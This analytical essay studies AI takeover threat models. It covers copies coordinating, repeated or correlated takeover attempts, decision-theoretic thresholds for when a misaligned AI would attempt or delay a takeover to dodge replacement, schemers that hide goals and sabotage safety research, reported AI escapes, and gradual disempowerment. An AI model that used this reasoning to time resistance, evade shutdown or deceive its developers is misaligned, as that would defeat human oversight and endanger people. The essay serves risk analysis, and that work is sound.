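Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also make it less applicable to an AI that is gaining power. Each agent in a team of four had only about a quarter of the budget, whereas an AI that added copies by acquiring more chips wouldn't have to split a fixed budget among them. The study's models, such as GPT-5, were also much weaker than the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

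Communication becomes a burden in large teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents joined, while token use grew with the square of the team's size. On logical reasoning, accuracy dropped by 27% when a team of eight replaced a single agent, although the test used an old model, Llama 3.1 70B. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the benefit of extra agents levelled off or reversed.

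We would expect the squared growth if every agent hears from every other. If each of n agents sends one message to each of the others, they send n × (n − 1) messages in total, which is 56 for eight agents and almost 100 million for 10,000. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million over nearly four days, so they must have either communicated much more selectively or posted messages that many could read. A well-organised team can evidently avoid most of this communication overhead.

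The limit on how finely a job can be divided is harder to avoid. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools for dividing and recombining work would let more copies be useful at once, but developing those tools takes time too.

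Teams have further problems when nobody can check the answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one team, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed team runs often finish without an error signal, and that AI judges can disagree about the cause.

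Copies of an AI would have no careers to protect, unlike the officers who misled Putin, but they could still talk each other into the same mistake. An AI advised by 10,000 copies of itself could be as badly informed about a cabinet's loyalties as an AI advised by one, and more confident in its judgment.

### How many copies could run?

Each copy needs computing power. Simon Willison calculated on his blog that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. OpenAI used a different model, whose running costs it hasn't published, but its executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*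 (2026). That is very little for four days' work by 10,000 skilled assistants, but enough for somebody to notice.

The world's total capacity is far larger. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. With the same share of this capacity, they could run 7 million to 51 million advanced agents.

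Forethought's report gives a much higher estimate, that by 2030 a single AI project could run between one and ten billion copies, each equivalent to a person, if AI became as efficient as the human brain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing that fast for three years after 2027, it would reach between 3 and 17 billion advanced agents by the end of 2030. A single project would have only part of that capacity, so Forethought's range looks high but not absurd.

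These agents are not necessarily as useful as people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated seven million "digital workers" by comparing the number of tokens AI systems process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. But that figure applies only to tasks that AI systems can already do, and however many copies there are, they can't do physical work such as carrying crates without robots.

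A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to leave an AI short of planners, but the chips it would need belong to somebody else. Ten thousand agents would take up only about one part in 3,300 of Epoch's lower estimate, so they could be hard to spot across the whole industry, though much easier to spot at a company that tracked what its own chips were doing. Millions of agents would need a large share of the world's data centres, and the owners would look for the cause when their customers' work stopped.

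### When sameness helps and when it hurts

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which helps a plot that needs everyone to stay loyal. Suppose a plan needs 200 people to stay loyal and each has a 99% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 stay loyal is only 13%. If 200 copies always made the same choice, the chance would be 99%, because there would be only one decision.

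But copies that think alike are worse at catching each other's mistakes. If five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time, while five copies that think alike will miss it 30% of the time. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins with the same biases could have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than just Einstein and Niels Bohr.

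Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied, perhaps more varied than human teams. A plotting AI would want its copies to think differently from one another but share its goals. It isn't obvious that it could have both, because further training that gave a copy new habits of thought might also give it new goals.

Even unaltered copies might not stay on the same side. One may work for a ministry and another for a bank, with different instructions and records, and an AI's behaviour depends heavily on both. Sharing a goal can also set copies against each other. If every copy wants to keep itself running, two copies that need the same chip are rivals.

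Copies don't always behave identically either, as METR found when it ran agents on the same task several times. If each of 10,000 copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a person about the plan, about ten would tell someone. Copying was supposed to reduce the number of conspirators in Grimes's model to nearly zero, but copies that might reveal the plan would raise it again.

### What happens to the frictions of recruitment

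An AI that could copy itself would not need to find, train or pay recruits for digital work. Copies would also lack some common human reasons for betrayal, such as fear for their families or hope of a reward from the police. Coordination would be easier but would still take effort. The risk of betrayal would probably be much lower if the copies shared a goal, but that assumption has the least evidence behind it.

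Using copies would also create new problems for an AI. A company can duplicate a model and question each copy in a different way, which police can't do with a human plotter. If the company found a hidden goal in one copy, it would have good reason to suspect all of them and could stop every copy on its own computers at once. Forethought recommends that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, with access to the models' inner workings and training data. It also warns that the auditors might fail if their AI tools were much weaker than the company's.

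Companies also keep replacing their models. OpenAI switched its agents to a more highly trained version partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, which lasted less than four days. A misaligned AI would have to act before its successor arrived or hope that the successor shared its goals. If a government bought its AI systems from several companies, as Forethought advises, a misaligned model from one company would also have to get help from the other companies' models or get past them. If it asked for their help, it would risk being reported, much like a human plotter who approaches a stranger.

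Copying therefore makes the most difference to attempts at local power, where a few thousand agents could do nearly all the work for which a human gang would need recruits. An AI that tried to take over a state today would have plenty of planners but no troops. That would change if governments gave machines the jobs of soldiers and officials, and the low rate of coups in established democracies would then be a poor guide to the risk.

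## Many attempts, at once or in turn

Colonels who fail to overthrow a government rarely get to try again, because most of them end up dead, in exile or in prison. AI might get many chances. Companies run huge numbers of copies and keep releasing new models, so one failure need not be the last attempt. If there are n attempts, and each succeeds with chance p independently of the others, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

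If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works, and 300 give 95%. Even if friction cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, a thousand attempts would again give 63%. The AI would need only one success, so humans would have to stop every attempt. On this argument, friction only delays a takeover, however unlikely each attempt is to succeed.

### Attempts that fail for the same reason

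The attempts may not be independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of working, and that otherwise no attempt can work. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but more attempts now help much less:

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if only a vulnerable world allows success |
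|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Whenever all the attempts share the same unknown chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is lower than the simple formula gives for their average chance. Each failure is also evidence that later attempts will fail. In this example, ten failures lower the chance that the world is vulnerable from 10% to under 4%, and the next attempt's chance of success from 1% to under 0.4%.

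Ten thousand copies of one model would amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent attempts, because copies tend to fail at the same tasks. Carlsmith also expects misalignment to be highly correlated across copies, and somewhat correlated even across models from different companies that use similar training methods.

However, correlation can help AIs if they need to overwhelm the people responding. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of going rogue in a given month, and humans can handle four at once but not five. If the AIs act independently, five or more will go rogue in about one month in 600. If they all respond to the same trigger, all ten will go rogue in about one month in ten.

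*On first critical tries in AI alignment* describes some events that could trigger several attempts close together. A war or natural disaster could improve many AIs' chances of seizing power at the same time. One AI's open attempt could also prompt others to act without coordinating, perhaps because they expect a crackdown and want to act before it comes. If two AIs escape six months apart, humans may have regained control by the time the second one acts, but that is much less likely if they escape a few days apart.

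### Many routes to disaster

Attempts would have less in common if they took different routes. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) responds to critics who say that takeover stories depend on too many specific details. Sotala agrees that they do, but argues that there are many such stories and that any one of them could be disastrous if it came true. If five independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%.

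An AI could gain the freedom to act without escaping. Its owners might release it to make money, for ideological reasons or because they trust it. It might also stay formally confined but effectively run a company, because its advice has always been right and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Sotala thinks an AI might need to surpass people in only one "crucial capability", such as manipulating people or cyberwarfare, and writes in the full chapter that such capabilities could emerge well before superintelligence.

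This is a good reason not to feel safe after finding a flaw in one scenario. But many of these routes lead to disaster without giving an AI lasting power. Sotala distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world, from a major one, which would let it cause a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. In one of his scenarios, several AIs with poor odds of success turn on humanity and do terrible damage, but people contain them before they can take over.

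Routes that look different may also share steps. If every way of taking over a state requires soldiers to obey, and there is only a 20% chance that they will, the total chance of success can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that people working on AI safety increasingly rely on several layers of protection, because any technique can fail. Layering helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

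### When humans learn from failures

When attempts come one after another, a failed attempt gives humans a chance to prevent the next. Suppose each failure has a chance d of ending the whole campaign, for instance because the company finds the AI's hidden goal and removes it. The total chance of success, T, is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing, getting away with it and starting again from the same position:

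T = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)T, which gives T = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Total chance if each attempt has a 1% chance | Total chance if each attempt has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

If p and d are both small, T is roughly p / (p + d). The outcome then depends on which comes first, the AI's first success or the humans' first effective response. An AI with a 1% chance of success per attempt has even odds of eventually succeeding only if 99 out of 100 failures lead to no effective response.

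Gradual learning works about as well. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure halves the odds of the next, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is only about 2%, even with unlimited attempts. If each failure cuts the odds by a twentieth, that chance is about 18%.

But AIs can improve too. Suppose there is one attempt a year, starting with a 1% chance of success, and that chance doubles each year because newer models are more capable. The chance that at least one of the first six attempts succeeds is then 51%. To stop the yearly chance from rising, humans would have to improve their defences at least as fast as the models improved.

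Noticing a failure and fixing its cause are separate problems. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, models a workforce of cooperative and uncooperative AI systems that builds future AI. The model has separate settings for the share of misbehaviour that developers' checks cover and how quickly developers correct it. Quicker corrections don't help with misbehaviour that nobody is checking for.

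Governments' responses to failed coups give some idea of how large d can be. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) found that authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges after surviving a coup stayed in power longer, while democratic leaders gained nothing from purges. The purges may not be the whole cause, since a leader secure enough to carry out a harsh purge might have lasted anyway.

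After a coup failed in 1975, for example, Libya's Muammar Gaddafi cut the ruling council from twelve members to five, then abolished it and gave sensitive army posts to members of his tribe. Further coup attempts failed in 1980 and 1993, and he stayed in power until 2011.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *The Coup Trap* describes research showing that countries that have had coups are much more likely to have more. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, found that a coup in the past five years was associated with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. The project doesn't separate failed coups from successful ones, so it can't show whether failure deters later attempts.

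These findings are compatible, because a purge can remove one group of plotters without fixing what gave them their opportunity. In the LSE project, the best predictor of coups was the military's influence over the government, which a purge may leave intact. Some countries are also more vulnerable than others, as in the vulnerable world example, so attempts cluster where they can succeed. An AI company that deletes a misaligned model but keeps the training method that produced it is in a similar position to a government that executes the plotters but leaves the army in control of politics.

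The AI incidents of 2026 show how companies respond to alarming failures, though none is known to have been an attempt to seize power. OpenAI's first fixes after the Hugging Face attack didn't prevent the September escape, but its second round of fixes went considerably further and included cutting off internet access during training.

That suggests a moderately high d for an incident as conspicuous as a break-in at another company. It is probably much lower for small failures, since OpenAI took months to discover its agents' message board. OpenAI's changes also limit what its agents can do but don't necessarily make them unwilling to try. The changes protect only OpenAI, so another company's model could still exploit the same weakness unless the companies shared what they learned.

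An AI could make all its attempts at once, so that humans couldn't learn from one before the next. But a hundred simultaneous plots are harder to hide than one. If each had an independent 5% chance of being exposed beforehand, humans would have a 99% chance of discovering at least one, and they could use its records to find the rest.

### When an attempt is worth making

All these formulas take the number of attempts as given, but an AI that expects to fail may not try. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The choice depends on how content the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is.

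Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to leave her normal life and hide abroad, and if she fails, she may go to prison. An employee who likes her job and hates lying will probably stay honest, even though the money would be useful.

People who argue that an AI would try to take over often skip this comparison by assuming that takeover would be easy. If it isn't, friction can reduce the number of attempts as well as each attempt's chance of success.

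Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts this kind of choice into mathematical form. An AI receives a reward r at each step while it is running, and at each step there is a chance s that humans shut it down for good. It cares slightly less about later rewards, multiplying their value by γ for every step it has to wait. Its two options are worth

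obeying: r / (1 − γ(1 − s))

taking over: γr / (1 − γ) − C

where C is the cost of the takeover. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, obeying is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r minus the cost. The AI therefore takes over if the cost is less than about 49r.

Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, which leaves friction out except as a cost. We can add it by giving the attempt a chance p of success, and assuming that it costs nothing and that a failed AI gets no further reward. The AI then tries only if p × γr / (1 − γ) is greater than the value of obeying. With γ still at 0.99, the minimum odds are:

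| Chance of shutdown at each step | Minimum chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI that expects to be shut down soon will accept poor odds of success, as coup plotters do when they expect arrest. Threatening to shut down every suspicious model could therefore encourage desperate attempts, although it would also leave those models less time to prepare.

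These thresholds assume that the AI gets as much from each step of obedience as from each step of power, which may be badly wrong. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make a dozen during training before its developers corrected it, or 10⁷⁰ after a takeover, so it would attempt a takeover even with a tiny chance of success. An AI that wanted only one paperclip would have much less reason to take that risk. So friction would deter some misaligned AIs and hardly affect others, and nobody knows which kind developers are more likely to create.

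### Waiting for better odds

An AI deterred by poor odds today may try to seize power when the odds improve. Saklakov argues that if conditions never change, an AI should act at once or not at all, because waiting only adds to the risk of shutdown. Waiting makes sense if the AI expects its position to get better, perhaps because people are building more capable robots or giving AI systems more authority.

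Suppose an AI can make only one attempt and gets nothing it values from obeying. Its odds are 5% now and rise by five percentage points a month, but each month there is a chance m that the company replaces it. It should wait another month if

(1 − m) × next month's odds > this month's odds

If m is 10%, the AI should wait eight months, until its odds of success reach 45%. It has only a 43% chance of avoiding replacement that long, so its overall chance of success is about 19%, compared with 5% if it acts immediately. If m is 30%, it should act after two months, when its odds are 15%, and its overall chance is about 7%. With no risk of replacement, it should wait until its odds stop improving.

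If an AI can safely wait, friction mostly just delays it. The AI makes fewer attempts than an impatient one would, but each is more likely to work. If the AI might lose its opportunity while it waits, friction still lowers its overall chance of success.

*Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that an AI could lose its chance to seize power if further training changed its goals or the company replaced it with a newer model. It proposes that an AI would weigh how fast its goals were changing against how fast its odds of success were improving. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be weaker than people expect, and still worse than humans at many tasks. A commenter adds that such an AI might not reason well about when to act, so some would probably try too early and others would wait too long.

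Newer models are a problem for a patient AI because they may not share its goals. Carlsmith describes three successive models, of which only the third will be able to escape. The first gains little by hiding its goals and cooperating unless the third will want similar things. It might try to influence how the company trains its successors, but it would have to know how to do this and avoid detection, and then the second model would have to do the same for the third. Some AIs would also be too impatient to wait, such as one that cares only about the next six months when the opportunity is a year away.

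Rivalry between AIs also adds pressure to act early. Sotala notes that if two AIs could each take over after enough preparation, each has to worry that the other will move first. Either might then act despite poor odds because it expects worse odds later.

*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes taking advantage of this weak position. A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals while it looks for ways to gain power. An early one might have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future and should expect better models to replace it. Humans could offer to donate money to a foundation that would further the AI's interests if the AI reveals its misalignment and helps make later models safe. In Carlsmith's comparison, this would make the best alternative to seizing power more attractive. The main difficulty is trust,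 because the AI can't be sure that humans will pay, and humans may not be able to check for years whether the AI kept its side of the bargain.

In a story set in 2028, Redwood illustrates what might happen without a deal. A misaligned model finds several security holes at its company but sees no promising way to take over, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. Because there has been no major incident, the company's leaders and governments see no need to slow down. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. Friction kept the first model from attempting a takeover, but it also meant that people saw no failed attempt that could have warned them about the second model.

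## From one organisation to the world

How much friction an AI would meet depends on how much power it wants. Local, national and global power differ in what the AI would have to control, for how long and against whom:

| | Local power | National power | Global power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to control | Some accounts and computers, perhaps a few managers | The armed forces, the ministries and the main sources of revenue | Enough force and industry to defeat any group of opponents |
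| For how long | Hours to months | Years | Permanently |
| Against whom | The owner's staff and the police | Officers, courts, the public and foreign governments | Every remaining government, company and rival AI |
| Main sources of friction | The AI's own errors and the owner's monitoring | People who waver or talk, and facts the AI can't check | All of these, plus supplies and the lack of a rehearsal |

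Seizing more power gets easier in some ways as an AI's power grows. An AI that controlled a country could collect taxes, order equipment openly and arrest its opponents, which would help it against the next country. But other governments would have seen what happened and would be preparing to resist.

A rough calculation with invented odds shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI had to overcome all nine, one after another, with an 80% chance of success against each. Its chance of overcoming all of them would be 13%. If its first success alarmed the other eight and cut its chances against each of them to 60%, the overall chance would fall to about 1%. If the first success instead brought in enough resources to raise those chances to 95%, the overall chance would be 53%.

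### Why there is no base rate

About half of open coup attempts succeed, but there is no similar figure for attempts to rule the world, because hardly anybody has seriously tried and nobody has succeeded. Most famous conquerors wanted no more than a continent. The British Empire, the largest in history, covered about a quarter of the world's land at its peak. It took more than three centuries to reach that size and lost most of that territory within the next fifty years.

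A record of failures does put an upper limit on the success rate, but a loose one. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Five failures give a limit of 45%, and ten give 26%. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 failures, and there haven't been nearly that many real attempts in history.

Even the loose limit rests on the assumption that an AI's attempt would resemble the earlier ones. An AI could send orders far faster than Genghis Khan, whose messengers rode horses, but it could also face enemies with nuclear weapons.

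### Small armies and large empires

The nearest precedents are small forces that took large parts of the world. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses three of them to argue that an AI could start with few resources and win with only a moderate advantage. He was answering people who thought an AI would have to become stronger than everyone else combined.

Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace, then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years after 1506, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

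Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better than their opponents', but not by enough to explain the results. He attributes the rest to cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been capturing African ports for more than a century. The conquerors also met plenty of friction. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived, and Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war before they finished conquering Peru.

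Historians have corrected the popular version of these stories. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall rejects the idea that a few outnumbered Spaniards brought down great empires at astonishing speed. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, the conquerors' local allies vastly outnumbered them, and the conquest was in many ways a civil war between native peoples. This is not a fringe view, and Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complains that earlier historians had already dealt with much of what the book sets out to correct.

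Kokotajlo's figures support the correction. He puts Cortés's army for the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 at about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so the Spanish made up roughly 1% of it. Many of the local warriors had joined because they hated Aztec rule. In Peru, the Spanish took about forty years to establish full control. Albuquerque wanted only ports. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea to its rivals.

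Disease also helped, though people disagree about how much. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Inca Empire was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, so even if disease had killed 90% of the defenders, the survivors would still have outnumbered his original force a hundred to one. But a society that loses most of its people may lose far more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses too.

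These cases also suffer from a selection effect. Kokotajlo denies picking only winners, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But some expeditions against smaller targets failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.

The conquests are still good evidence that a newcomer doesn't have to overpower everyone if the locals are already divided. Kokotajlo suggests that a future conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge. Rivalries between countries make this plausible. But Cortés's allies had little reason to foresee that Spain would break its treaties and rule them too, whereas for decades films have shown AIs turning on their makers.

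The East India Company took a much slower route. Founded in 1600, it spent about 150 years trading from posts along India's coast. In 1757, its commander Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey after persuading Mir Jafar, who led the army of Bengal's ruler, to change sides. Eight years later, the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The money helped pay for an army of mostly Indian soldiers, who conquered more territory that the company could tax. By the 1850s, it controlled most of India, directly or through dependent princes.

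The company did use its local power to gain national power, and friction mostly delayed this. But many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the following year. Parliament had always been able to withdraw the company's powers, just as an AI's owners can switch it off. The owners may hesitate, though, if they have come to depend on the AI.

### Keeping power

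A group can seize a capital overnight, but it then has to run the country. In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu (2024) found that leaders who came to power through coups lasted about 5.7 years on average, counting only those who survived the first six months. Of 308 leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 158 (51%) also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of leaders who took office by normal means. Staying in office doesn't guarantee results either. O'Rourke found that even the covert American operations that replaced a government often disappointed Washington.

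If the risk of losing power stayed constant, a ruler with an average tenure of 5.7 years would have about a 3% chance of lasting 20 years. A takeover, as defined here, has to be irreversible, and an AI would have to keep its risk of losing power below 0.7% a year just to have an even chance of lasting a century.

An AI has some advantages over a general, since it doesn't grow old and wouldn't need to name an heir who might become impatient. But Zhu also reports that coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders who left office irregularly, so the main danger to a ruler comes from insiders. An AI's insiders might include human officials, rival AIs and copies of itself whose goals had changed.

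If one of those rivals won, the first AI would lose power, but humans wouldn't necessarily regain it. People living in a colony gained little when one governor overthrew another. The short careers of coup leaders are therefore better evidence about how long a particular AI would rule than about whether humans would recover control.

### Extinction is a different task

An AI could take control of the world without killing everyone, and the reverse is also conceivable. A 2025 RAND study looked only at extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't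 estimate a probability because they doubted such numbers were useful.

RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis, because some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and could make the Earth uninhabitable. Even so, their report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect."

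The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to want that outcome, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and get people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained it had died, which is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Scientific American reports that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. Apart from the motive, these are mostly the problems of secrecy and supply that human plotters face, on a far larger scale.

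The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to three methods that people thought of. The criticism is fair, because failing to find a method is weak evidence that none exists. A commenter replied that the critics should describe a better method, but they could be right that one exists without being able to describe it.

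The group's more important objection is that taking control requires far less killing. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. The deaths alone don't explain the surrender, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. Germany also needed Dutch officials to run the country. It lost control five years later because foreign armies defeated it, but an AI that ruled the whole world would face no foreign armies.

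Extinction and control therefore involve different kinds of friction. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to reach every village, but it wouldn't need anybody's obedience afterwards. An AI trying to rule could ignore most villages, but it would need many people or machines to keep doing what it wanted. Being numerous and scattered protects humans much better against extinction than against losing control. An AI already in control could take its time over anything else it wanted to do.

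A misaligned AI might prefer to keep people alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that a patient AI with no rivals would behave like a sensible autocrat, taking part of what people produce and leaving them enough to go on producing. People would also have some bargaining power, because they could threaten to make only what they needed to survive, and an AI can't steal goods that don't exist. This would limit the AI's power, but only while human work was useful to it.

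### Power that people hand over

An AI doesn't have to seize power that people give it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI ever plotted against it. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of America's national income, and consumer spending about 70% of its economy. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials.

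If machines did all this work better and more cheaply, those reasons to look after people would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live off oil money, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Competition would speed up the change, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. The companies that gained could spend their profits lobbying for rules that favoured more automation.

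In the milder version of this future, people might be richer than ever while machines made more and more of the decisions. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford the basics.

Other people are the main source of friction in a coup, so most of the friction disappears when they delegate to an AI willingly. The AI has nothing to hide, nobody has to betray a colleague, and the AI's owners spend billions on its chips and electricity. Its mistakes also matter less, because the people who want to use it have good reason to fix them.

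The remaining friction is that changing how people work takes time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. Governments may be slower than companies. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades.

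These delays would become a limit on AI power only if people decided to keep certain jobs for themselves and stuck to that decision while others gained an advantage by handing those jobs to AI.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a misaligned AI, but a misaligned AI would benefit greatly from it. Zhu compared coups with autocoups, in which a leader already in office illegitimately stays on. Of 110 autocoup attempts, 87 succeeded (79%), and the leaders lasted about 11 more years on average. Leaders choose when to attempt an autocoup, as coup plotters do, so the success rate is partly a selection effect. Still, a leader who already controls the police and the budget has far fewer people to win over than a colonel plotting a coup. An AI that people had put in charge of many offices, and perhaps of soldiers' work too, would have a similar advantage.

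People could also lose the chance to prevent a takeover before anyone noticed one. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. In one of his examples, AI systems earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of powerful positions. In another, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously. The AIs might not rule anything until years after it was too late to change course.

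That date would be hard to identify, even afterwards. Kokotajlo accepts that influence could fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day. Campaigners can also be wrong about when a cause is lost. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and restricted tobacco advertising, though rich industries had defended both for decades.

Once people have handed over enough work, friction starts to protect the AI, because the people who want to take power back now have the difficult plan to carry out. They have to agree on what to do, persuade others to join before joining looks safe, and find people to do all the jobs the machines were doing. A company that dismissed its accountants years ago can't easily switch off the AI that replaced them in the week its taxes are due. A government would find it much harder to switch off the systems running its hospitals, courts and power grid.

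### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the main fault of Kulveit's scenario is that it is too smooth. In the scenario, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and almost nothing pushes the other way. Real societies argue, organise and fight back. People also respond to what they expect to happen. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could cause a political upheaval before AI was able to take over anything. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

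Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say people might well notice the problem but still struggle to stop it, because a country that resisted could fall behind its rivals, and governments with AI-run surveillance could prevent protests before they grew. That answer is reasonable for the later stages but less convincing for the early ones, when governments still depend on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

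Not every oil state fits the pessimistic view either. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were already strong. A country might do equally well with AI if, before people lost their bargaining power, it settled who would control the systems and who would share the profits.

Conflict wouldn't necessarily help humans keep control. Jedlička expects it to widen the range of possible futures, but doesn't claim that all of them are safe. A frightened government might ban AI from its army, or it might rush to put AI in command because it thought a rival was about to do the same.
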